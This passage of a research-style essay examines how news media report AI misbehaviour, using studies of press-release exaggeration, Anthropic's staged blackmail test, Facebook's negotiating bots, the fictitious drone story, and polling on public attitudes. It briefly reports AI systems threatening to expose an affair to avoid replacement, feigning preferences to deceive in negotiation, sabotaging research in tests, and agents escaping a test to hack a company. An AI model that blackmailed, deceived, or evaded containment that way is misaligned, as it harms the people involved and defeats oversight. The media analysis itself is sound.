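A rough calculation from these figures suggests that most exaggeration in this sample appeared before journalists became involved, though a substantial part did not. Suppose 100 press releases each lead to one story. Of the 40 with exaggerated advice, about 23 would lead to exaggerated stories, as would about 10 of the other 60. Roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories would then have followed an exaggerated release. The same calculation gives about 70% for causal claims and just over 80% for animal research.

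The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a reporter might each have exaggerated a striking finding independently. The team also used the scientific paper as the standard, so they could not detect exaggeration in the paper itself. They found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, which weakens the usual excuse for writing them.

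Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the original study with research from 2014 and 2015. A related analysis, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstatement in releases was still strongly linked to overstatement in news. The share of releases that overstated a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study had received wide publicity. Press officers may have responded to the criticism, but the margins of error overlap and other changes could explain the drop.

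The blackmail story only partly follows this pattern. Anthropic's system card contained the main caveats, and the worst early overstatements appeared in newsrooms' own headlines. The 2026 errors about the 96% figure fit the health findings better, because they followed a company statement that had left out the scenario. The May test is also harder to check than a health press release, which a reporter can compare with a peer-reviewed paper, because Anthropic designed the test, ran it and wrote the only full account of it.

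### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017, researchers from Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper about chatbots that bargain. Two bots had to divide some books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each bot. The researchers first trained the bots on 5,808 negotiations between people, then let them practise on each other and rewarded them for the points they earned.

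The reward did not depend on writing good English. When both bots kept learning, their messages drifted into repetition such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot fixed while the other learned, which held the conversation closer to English. Facebook mentioned the problem in passing in its blog post, saying the agents had "developed their own language".

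In July, the magazine Fast Company published an article about that drift and asked in the headline whether humans should stop AI from inventing languages. The researchers had changed a training setting, but by the end of the month newspapers including The Sun and The Telegraph were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language. Some articles suggested that the researchers had been frightened. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI.

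The paper also described something closer to real misbehaviour. The bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later appear to compromise by giving it up. No one had programmed them to do this. A reporter could have written an interesting and accurate story about it, but the invented shutdown story seems to have spread further.

The fact-checking site Snopes rated the shutdown claim false within days, and several news outlets soon explained what had happened. But USA Today was still debunking the claim in July 2021, four years later.

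### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's written summary described what sounded like an experiment in which a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send it orders.

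The story spread worldwide in early June. Business Insider asked the Air Force about it, and a spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, although he still considered the outcome plausible. The society added his statement to its summary.

Many headlines about the drone said the killing took place in a simulation. This made them look careful, but the main error remained, because there had been no simulation. The Facebook reporters had misread a real experiment that anyone could look up, whereas the drone story was based only on a summary of a talk, with no paper, software or date. Asking Hamilton who had run the test, and when, would probably have stopped the story.

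This correction also spread fairly widely. The Guardian and other large outlets ran separate stories on the denial, and Vice, which had helped to spread the original story, rewrote its headline. But people who had already read or shared the original may not have seen the correction, and there seems to be no public count of how many did. Outlets that revise an article also do not always change its headline. The BBC updated its blackmail report two weeks after publication but kept the original headline.

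### "Scheme", "wants" and "threatens"

Much of the criticism of AI reporting is about anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine in terms normally used for people. Edwards (2025) argued against it in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica. If a self-propelled lawnmower runs over someone's foot, he wrote, we look for a fault and for the people who made the mower, rather than claim that it "decided" to cause the injury. On this view, a headline about a model that "refuses" to shut down presents an engineering failure as a character flaw and draws attention away from the company.

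*AnthroScore* (2024), a paper that presents a way to measure anthropomorphic language in text, argues that such language exaggerates what technology can do and so encourages both misplaced trust and overblown fear. It also lists some benefits of human terms, including that they give readers an intuition for how a system behaves and help people who know little about technology.

The case for these words is stronger than that list suggests. "Claude threatened to reveal the affair" is short, and anyone with the transcript can check it. "The system produced text of a kind that would function as a threat" is a longer way to say the same thing, and may hide how serious the message would be for its recipient. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that we can often predict a complex system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whatever is happening inside it. Chess players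 do this when they say that a computer wants to trade queens.

It is better to judge a word by what it leads us to expect of the AI than by whether it is a word we normally use for humans. "Threatened" describes one message, while "wants to survive" implies a stable aim, which should appear in many situations and whatever the AI is called. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's explanation, reports a result that fits poorly with such an aim: in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treats such prompts as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as stories about AI usually go. If so, "wants to survive" would be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. Fox Business's phrase "isn't afraid"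 has no support, because the test did not measure fear.

"Scheme" is a harder case because researchers, including those at Apollo Research, use it as a technical term. A reporter can reasonably repeat the word if the article describes the hidden conduct. Without that description, most readers will assume the ordinary meaning, which includes malice.

### Does the wording change readers' minds?

Critics of anthropomorphic language have often assumed that it affects readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this in the United States and analysed 815 responses. In the main part of the experiment, participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as those that choose YouTube videos. For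 each technology, one version used human terms and the other avoided them. For instance, one text said that no one fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence on 12 of 13 measures favoured no difference between the versions' effects on readers, and the evidence on the last was inconclusive. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on one measure, how well AI would perform as a teacher. Anthropomorphic wording also did not seem to change how much responsibility readers assigned to developers. This counts against the fear that such wording lets companies escape blame, at least after one reading.

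The remaining 97 of the 815 responses came from people who read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they reported less confidence in safety testing. The result on testing is less secure, because the questions about it differed before and after the reading and these readers had no comparison group. Still, the experiment suggests that an article's content matters more than its choice of verbs.

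An earlier experiment had a similar result. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examined descriptions of AI products and found that some combinations of product and wording appeared to influence trust more than human terms alone did.

Neither result shows that tabloid wording is harmless. Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles and made only mild changes to the wording, so they did not test anything like "turning evil". They also measured opinions after a single session, and a small effect could build up over years of headlines. For the blackmail story, though, their findings suggest that an editor with little time should restore the missing facts about the test before reconsidering the verb.

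### Checks for reporters and readers

In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, based on more than 50 articles from major outlets. Their list includes attributing agency to AI, repeating a company's promotional terms, misstating what a study found, reporting performance figures without caveats and playing down limitations. They also warn against treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties. Most of the errors in the blackmail coverage fit one of these headings. A shorter set of checks would have caught nearly all of them, and the drone story as well:

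1. **Find the original account.** It should say who ran the test, when and on which system. If no such account exists, ask the person making the claim for one.
2. **Ask what else the system could have done.** A choice between two options shows less about ordinary behaviour than a free choice does.
3. **Complete the sentence "in X% of runs, this model did this in this scenario".** If any part is missing, the figure is not ready to print. NDTV's 3% would have failed at "this model".
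4. **Check who spoke the quoted words.** A "yes" to a leading question is not a quotation of the question.
5. **Match the verb to the evidence.** A transcript can show a threat or a false statement. It can't show fear.

Shibu's headline is a good one to rewrite, because her article already contains most of the necessary facts. The original reads "New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down", followed by "Self-Preservation" in quotation marks. The first check leads to the system card, which describes a fictional engineer and not "you". The second supplies the restricted choice, and the third replaces a prediction with a result. "Self-preservation" goes because it names a motive. A more accurate version would be:

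**Given only blackmail or replacement, Claude usually chose blackmail in a staged test**

The first paragraph could then read, "Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair in 84% of runs of a safety test. The company had designed the scenario so that the model could either make the threat or accept replacement by a system that shared its values."

The new headline is 13 words long, two fewer than the old one. It keeps the blackmail, which is the surprising part, and the word "chose", which is anthropomorphic but describes what the transcripts show. It loses the sense of personal danger, and some readers would probably scroll past it. The health studies offer only limited reassurance about losing readers, because they measured whether newsrooms picked up a press release, not whether readers clicked on the story.

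## Whose interests shape the coverage?

An editor who replaces an alarming headline with an accurate one may lose readers, and so has a financial reason to keep the alarming one. Reporters, AI companies and donors also have reasons to prefer certain kinds of AI story. Some of these interests favour alarm and others favour praise, and researchers have measured few of their effects directly.

### Access, early copies and interviews

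AI companies control much of what reporters need. They decide who interviews their executives, and they can give chosen outlets a paper or product before its release, usually under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time). Early access can make reporting more accurate, because nobody can read a 120-page system card properly in the hour after it appears. But it also lets the company choose the subject of the story, and reporters who hope to receive more early copies have a reason to go easy on the company.

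*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with British technology journalists. One estimated that they received an email mentioning AI at least once a day. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Reporters short of time tended to go back to people who had given them usable quotes before. A tabloid reporter described rewording material that other journalists had gathered, so a single company interview can end up in many articles.

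The makers of *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, had unusually good access and interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that reviewers praised this access, and that their most common complaint was that the film was too deferential to the people it interviewed. The director's interviewing style may explain this better than a trade of soft treatment for access, because reviewers thought he was just as uncritical of campaigners against AI, who had much less access to offer.

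Access can also give reporters material that a company would not have chosen to publish, such as the Anthropic researcher's remark to The New Yorker's Gideon Lewis-Kraus about wanting vivid results for policymakers. We expect dependence on access to make coverage friendlier to companies overall, but no study seems to have compared what reporters write before and after a company grants or withdraws access.

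### Who gets quoted?

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of eight months of reporting by six British outlets, found that most articles about AI were tied to industry concerns and that industry was the largest group of sources. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles in the study were about an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

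Much of the press attention to AI academics also went to those with company ties. For their 2019 study, Brennen and colleagues searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received about 65% of the news mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Company press offices may have made these researchers prominent, or companies may have hired them because they were already prominent. Either way, a reader who sees a professor quoted may not realise that the professor also works for an AI company.

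Later findings differ on how far industry dominates, partly because the studies count different things. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) counted the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) counted the people quoted on language models in ten German newspapers and magazines. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Journalists supplied 62.6% of those interpretations, so the table leaves journalists out and recalculates the other groups' shares.

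| Study | Period | What it counted | Business | Science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Published 2018 | Individual sources | 33% | 17% |
| Barakat | January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |
| Lüders and colleagues | November 2022 to April 2024 | People quoted on language models | 30% | 30% |
| Zai and colleagues | November 2020 to November 2022 | Interpretations, without the journalists' own | 36% | 31% |

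In three of the four studies, business made up about a third of outside voices. The New York Times figure is much higher, but it covers only one newspaper over three months. In the two European-led studies from after 2018, scientists were also nearly level with business, which counts against the idea that companies simply run the debate.

An even split between business and science can still leave readers short of independent expertise. Lüders and colleagues also sorted the experts in German newspapers by what they knew. About 41% had practical skill in building AI systems, and about 20% could explain from research how the technology works. If these figures are right, readers were about twice as likely to hear from someone who builds AI systems as from someone who studies them. However, the coders did not agree closely enough on these categories for firm conclusions.

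Who is quoted probably affects the tone as well. Zai and colleagues found that business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic about AI, while campaign groups, citizens and non-scientific experts, who made up a small share of the voices, were the most critical. *Media representation of AI in Italy*, by Carrer and Chiusi (2026), examined 563 articles from four Italian dailies in mid-2024 and found no contributions from people whom AI had harmed. The newspapers described benefits through concrete examples, often relying on the developers' own claims, and treated risks mostly as distant or philosophical. The study's publisher, the Hermes Center, campaigns for digital rights and so has its own interest in seeing such groups quoted more.

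In the largest recent study, García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026, *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*) used a language model to extract the organisations mentioned in each of nearly 38,000 articles from eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. Economic actors appeared in about 85% of the articles, but a newspaper can mention OpenAI without giving its view. When Zai and colleagues tried automated counting, politicians' share of the voices rose from 3% to 33%, largely because the software counted people whom the articles named but did not quote.

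None of these studies looks separately at stories about AI misbehaviour. In most AI stories, a company obviously benefits from praise, but when a model threatens someone, critics suspect that the company may benefit from the alarm.

### Do developers advertise with fear?

The argument is that a model able to scheme must be clever, and customers will pay for a clever model. One reviewer of *The AI Doc*, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, made a version of this charge, writing that the first half gave so much time to extreme predictions from both enthusiasts and pessimists that it played like "an overlong advertisement for the technology". David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which is a charge about lobbying rather than sales.

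Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, mainly blames campaign groups and their donors. She argues that Anthropic's researchers engineered the blackmail result, and that the film misled viewers by letting an interviewee say that Claude "learned to do that on its own". She also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris has a leading role in the film. A grant from one such group to another is not evidence that developers make money from the warnings.

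Some evidence supports the charge against developers. The heads of three AI companies agreed to appear in a film that opens with predictions of human extinction, so they evidently did not expect appearing in it to ruin their business. They may also have wanted to answer the predictions. The Anthropic researcher's remark was about policymakers, which fits Sacks's theory better than the advertising one.

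If developers were using fear as advertising, we would expect them to emphasise findings that make a model look powerful and keep quiet about those that make it look badly built. We would also expect alarming results to appear in sales material, and customers to buy more after reading about them. If developers wanted favourable regulation, we would expect them to link their findings to specific rules that rivals would struggle to meet.

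Anthropic's May 2025 system card does not fit the advertising theory well. It covered the blackmail test in only about half a page, and it also disclosed that a dataset had been missing from training and that early versions of the model had obeyed harmful prompts. Competitors could have used both admissions in their sales pitches. A month later, Anthropic published a comparison in which its model had the highest blackmail rate.

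If flattering and damaging results both confirm the theory that companies publicise misbehaviour to promote their models, no disclosure could count against it. Treating a high blackmail rate as an advertisement for a model's ability creates this problem. The missing dataset is better evidence against the theory because it was a plain mistake that gave customers no reason to buy the model. Anthropic's announcement that attackers had used Claude Code in a large cyberattack is harder to classify, since it showed that the product was both dangerous and good enough for attackers to want.

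The theory better explains what companies leave out. The public learned of Meta's chatbot rules and its estimate of its revenue from scam advertising from Reuters, not from Meta. This is consistent with a preference for publicising dramatic, staged dangers over harm to actual users, but also with the wish to avoid embarrassment, which gives every company a reason to withhold bad news.

No study seems to have tested whether sales or company valuations rise after an alarming finding. Rising revenue alone would prove little, because a company with improving models would probably grow anyway. The evidence so far that companies deliberately use such findings as advertising is weak. The evidence that some researchers pick vivid demonstrations to influence policy is stronger, because one of them said so. Either motive would push coverage towards dramatic tests and away from duller faults.

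### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Publishers also do business with the companies they cover. In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, for example to train models or answer users' questions. According to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), OpenAI had ties to 19 news publishers and organisations by January 2025, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde. Under its agreement with Axios, OpenAI also paid for four new local newsrooms.

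Other money goes into newsroom technology. In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft committed $10 million to a programme for local news, half in cash and half in software credits. Each outlet would receive $500,000 to employ a specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). These specialists work on making the business sustainable and do not report on AI. But a newspaper that depends on a company's software has more to lose from a dispute with that company.

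In July 2026, OpenAI renewed its support for the American Journalism Project, which backs local news organisations, with another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits. Its executives gave the story to Axios as an exclusive, published as *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Axios had both funding from OpenAI and privileged access to it, but this doesn't show that either affected its reporting. Axios had also covered the blackmail test at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, in much the same terms as the BBC and many others.

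Some publishers have the opposite incentive. Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism* lists The New York Times, The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet and the Center for Investigative Reporting as having sued the two companies. A publisher suing over copyright may benefit if the public sees AI companies as reckless, so we would expect harsher coverage from it. The New York Times sued in December 2023, only days before Barakat's sample begins, yet two-thirds of the people it quoted worked in commercial technology. The lawsuit did not stop the paper from quoting industry sources, although an article can quote a company at length and still be hostile to it.

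Carrer and Chiusi's Italian study comes closest to measuring the effect of a publisher's own stake. It found that newspapers treated risks and benefits unevenly, with one major exception, copyright, which directly affects their income. This suggests that publishers notice a harm more readily when they suffer it themselves. A stronger test would follow the same outlets before and after they signed a deal or filed a lawsuit, and compare them with similar outlets that did neither. No such study seems to exist yet.

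### The attention that alarm earns

Publishers also sell their readers' attention to advertisers. Several journalists at tabloids and online outlets told Brennen and colleagues that they had to meet regular traffic targets. When deadlines were tight, the targets encouraged them to return to subjects that had drawn readers before. Nielsen describes Weiss-Blatt's related argument that parts of the press follow the rule "if it bleeds, it leads", and that stories about extinction divert attention from present problems such as discrimination.

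Most research has found coverage to be fairly positive, although this incentive should make it more alarming. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations" and an economic focus. Much of this research predates the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT, and coverage may have changed since. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which uses a language model to classify stories as positive, negative or neutral about AI, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

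Averaging over articles can also hide what people read. If a newspaper publishes ten cheerful articles about business software and one about blackmail, its coverage is mostly positive, but the blackmail story may attract more readers than the other ten together. Researchers would need readership figures for each article to measure how traffic affects AI coverage, but the studies here count only articles and voices.

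### The Tarbell Center and its donors

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

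The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022, pays early-career journalists to cover AI at established outlets. Its 2025–26 programme offered up to $50,000 per fellow for nine-month placements. Tarbell says it has supported more than 50 journalists, and its fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among Tarbell's other donors. Tani says Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, so a critic could also suspect the fellowship of favouring one AI company over another.

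Supporters of faster AI development say that newsrooms are accepting free labour from people with an ideology to promote. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* raised a similar objection from the political right. Tani, whose outlet briefly took a Tarbell fellow but published none of the fellow's work, thought the fellowship had produced real scoops. But he suggested that, with trust in the media so low, editors should think twice about reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view.

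Tarbell replies that a "strict firewall" separates its donors from its fellows' work. It says that editors at the host newsroom direct the fellows, and that Tarbell does not assign stories or suggest angles. It also says it selects applicants for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, whatever their ideology. Coefficient Giving says it has no part in coverage decisions.

These safeguards address the risk of a donor ordering or blocking a story, but they do less about the funding's subtler influence on what gets covered. The money pays for an additional AI reporter in a newsroom that might otherwise have hired someone to cover schools or courts, and people already worried about AI may be more likely to apply. We therefore expect more AI stories overall, and perhaps more about catastrophic risks and the conduct of AI companies. However, Tani notes that fellows have written favourably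 about AI and have criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding, not the accuracy of the report, and was itself paying for newsrooms at Axios.

The disclosure should have been the easiest safeguard to apply, yet NBC added it only after OpenAI complained. No study seems to have measured whether the fellowship biases coverage, though researchers could compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues covering AI at the same outlet. Independent judges may be harder to find. When Tani asked a leading thinker on ethics in non-profit media about the arrangement, that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

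## Does coverage change what the public attends to and believes?

The interests behind AI coverage matter less if the coverage has no effect on readers. A story about AI misbehaviour might lead people to pay more attention to AI, for example by posting about it. It might also change their beliefs, such as whether they think a model can threaten someone, or the policies they support. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a person can post about a blackmailing chatbot for a week without changing their views on regulation. Researchers have good experimental evidence that news increases attention for a few days and mixed evidence that it changes attitudes, but little of this research is about AI.

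### Letting a coin decide when to publish

The effect of news is hard to measure because editors choose stories they expect readers to want. If articles about a subject and public discussion of it rise together, either could be causing the other. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, got round this problem by persuading American news outlets to let chance decide when they published. The team recruited 48 mostly small outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. They repeated the following procedure 35 times:

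1. The researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and two to five outlets volunteered to cover it together.
2. The outlets agreed on a subject within that area and each prepared an article. They avoided breaking news, because the articles had to stay publishable for a couple of weeks.
3. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news. They would have avoided a fortnight with a presidential speech on immigration, for example.
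4. A coin toss decided in which of the two weeks the outlets published. In the other week, they tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.
5. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

The outlets published about three more articles in the policy area during the chosen week than during the other. On the first day, the number of posts rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400. The effect then shrank to nearly zero by the sixth day. Over the whole week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, which the paper describes as a 62.7% increase relative to an average day's volume. The increase was 10.4% relative to the week's total. The number of people posting also rose, so the extra posts did not all come from people who were already posting. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

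The balance of opinion in the posts moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the view taken in the articles. People who already agreed with the articles may have become more likely to post, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind. The evidence for the shift is also weaker than for the rise in posts.

The results may not carry over to AI. None of the 11 policy areas was about technology, and the experiment ended in March 2016, when social media worked differently. Many of the outlets were left-leaning political magazines, whose readers probably post about politics more than most people do. The researchers chose quiet weeks and planned articles, whereas a story like the blackmail test breaks suddenly and appears in many outlets at once, which could make its effect larger. When the team looked informally at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, they found that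 discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day. But three more articles may make little difference when AI is already in the news every day. The experiment is good evidence that news can increase discussion, but it can't reliably predict how much any AI story will do so.

### Learning a fact without changing an opinion

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, measured knowledge separately from attitudes and policy preferences. The German news site Focus Online let the researchers show volunteers a copy of its homepage with one story changed. Some readers saw a true report that crime had fallen, and others saw a false one that it had risen. The researchers asked readers three questions as soon as they clicked or scrolled, and afterwards told them which story had been false.

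Of the readers who saw the true report, 68.5% said crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the reports had almost no effect on how safe readers felt walking alone after dark or whether they wanted facial recognition in public places. The team found the same pattern with stories about unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. Each of the four experiments had more than 3,000 participants, so the team would probably have noticed a large effect on attitudes.

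By analogy, someone who reads about the blackmail test might learn that Claude made threats without becoming more afraid of AI or keener on regulating it. However, the German readers saw only a headline and a few sentences, once. Some of the policy questions were also only loosely connected to the news, since a reader could want more job training whether unemployment was rising or falling. And most adults have had much less time to form a view on AI than on crime, so AI news may change their attitudes more easily.

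Articles that argue for a position can change attitudes for longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, reports two experiments with five opinion pieces. Reading a piece moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted for at least a month. Their views on other subjects hardly moved. A column that uses the blackmail test to argue for a new law may therefore change support for a policy more than a plain report of the test would, although many people outside an experiment would never read the column.

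In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the articles about catastrophic AI risks also changed readers' attitudes, but the researchers questioned people right after they read the articles, so the change may not have lasted.

### What does AI coverage draw attention to?

If news directs attention, it matters which dangers the news covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares six countries more closely than the same team's 27-country study of AI harms. It examines 12,385 English-language articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described a negative effect of AI. A language model sorted the effects into seven categories. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories, and one article could mention several.

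| Type of risk | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Malicious use by people | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

A case like the blackmail test would probably belong in another category, unsafe or failing AI systems, which appeared in 21.4% of the Israeli articles and 20.0% of the American ones, the two highest shares. Even in those countries, readers more often saw AI described as a threat to jobs or a tool for criminals than as something that misbehaves by itself. The sample excludes paywalled articles, so it may not match what subscribers read.

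The team also compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% for outlets rated "left". The right-rated outlets more often mentioned malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%), as well as discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). When covering discrimination, the two groups often wrote about different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match.

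In stories about unsafe systems, left-leaning outlets tended to describe weak guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The researchers gave examples of this difference but did not count them, and only about 460 of the articles came from outlets rated "right". The sample ends seven months before the blackmail story, so it doesn't include partisan outlets' coverage of it.

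General polls show little sign that such coverage divides readers along party lines. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, with concern in both parties. A question this broad could hide disagreement, because a Republican worried about "woke" chatbots and a Democrat worried about biased mortgage software could give the same answer.

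Coverage can also influence whether people think they have any choice about AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the newspapers hyped AI but also reported conflicts over it between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared it to nuclear weapons and climate change. The newspapers tended to present AI's arrival as inevitable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

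If readers absorbed that message, they might worry about AI without wanting to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll in September that roughly fits this, with Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. But they were also optimistic about scientific advances in AI, which would explain the result just as well.

### What the polls show about particular incidents

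No published poll seems to have asked people whether they had heard of the blackmail test, or asked them the same questions about AI before and after it. Just over a year after the first headlines, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of American adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. This suggests that many people would not have recognised the story, though some may remember a blackmailing AI without remembering its name.

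A September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring awareness of a particular event. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of respondents said they had been following reports that leading AI developers wanted the technology to advance more slowly. But people often overstate how closely they follow the news, and the question concerned what companies said rather than what an AI system did.

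A few pollsters have repeated a question over time, which gives some idea of how answers have changed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) tracks how much people have heard about AI, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) tracks how much they feel they know about it.

| Poll | What it measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Heard or read "a lot" about AI | 47% (2025) | 48% (February 2026) |
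| Quinnipiac University Poll | Feel they know a great deal or a good amount about AI | 47% (April 2025) | 45% (March 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Think AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Self-reported knowledge of AI did not rise between the Quinnipiac polls taken before and after the blackmail story. Many people may still have learned one new fact about AI from the story, but that would not be enough for them to say they knew "a good amount".

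The Reuters/Ipsos result concerns belief. Between the two polls, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, so the August figure may already include some of the reaction to that. The September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

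Comparing different polls is even riskier. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative. The lower Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% does not show that concern fell over the summer, because YouGov asked about future effects and offered different answer options. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

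Support for AI safety policies is high, but it is hard to tell whether AI incidents raised it. In the September poll, 55% of respondents said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of that month, found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Without answers to the same questions from before the summer, these figures can't show a change. The Quinnipiac poll also found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, although 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Support for safety standards may therefore come as much from concern about scams and deepfakes as from stories of AI systems acting alone.

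### Why might concern rise anyway?

Even a large rise in concern would not prove that press coverage had caused it, because other things changed at the same time. In June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans already worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

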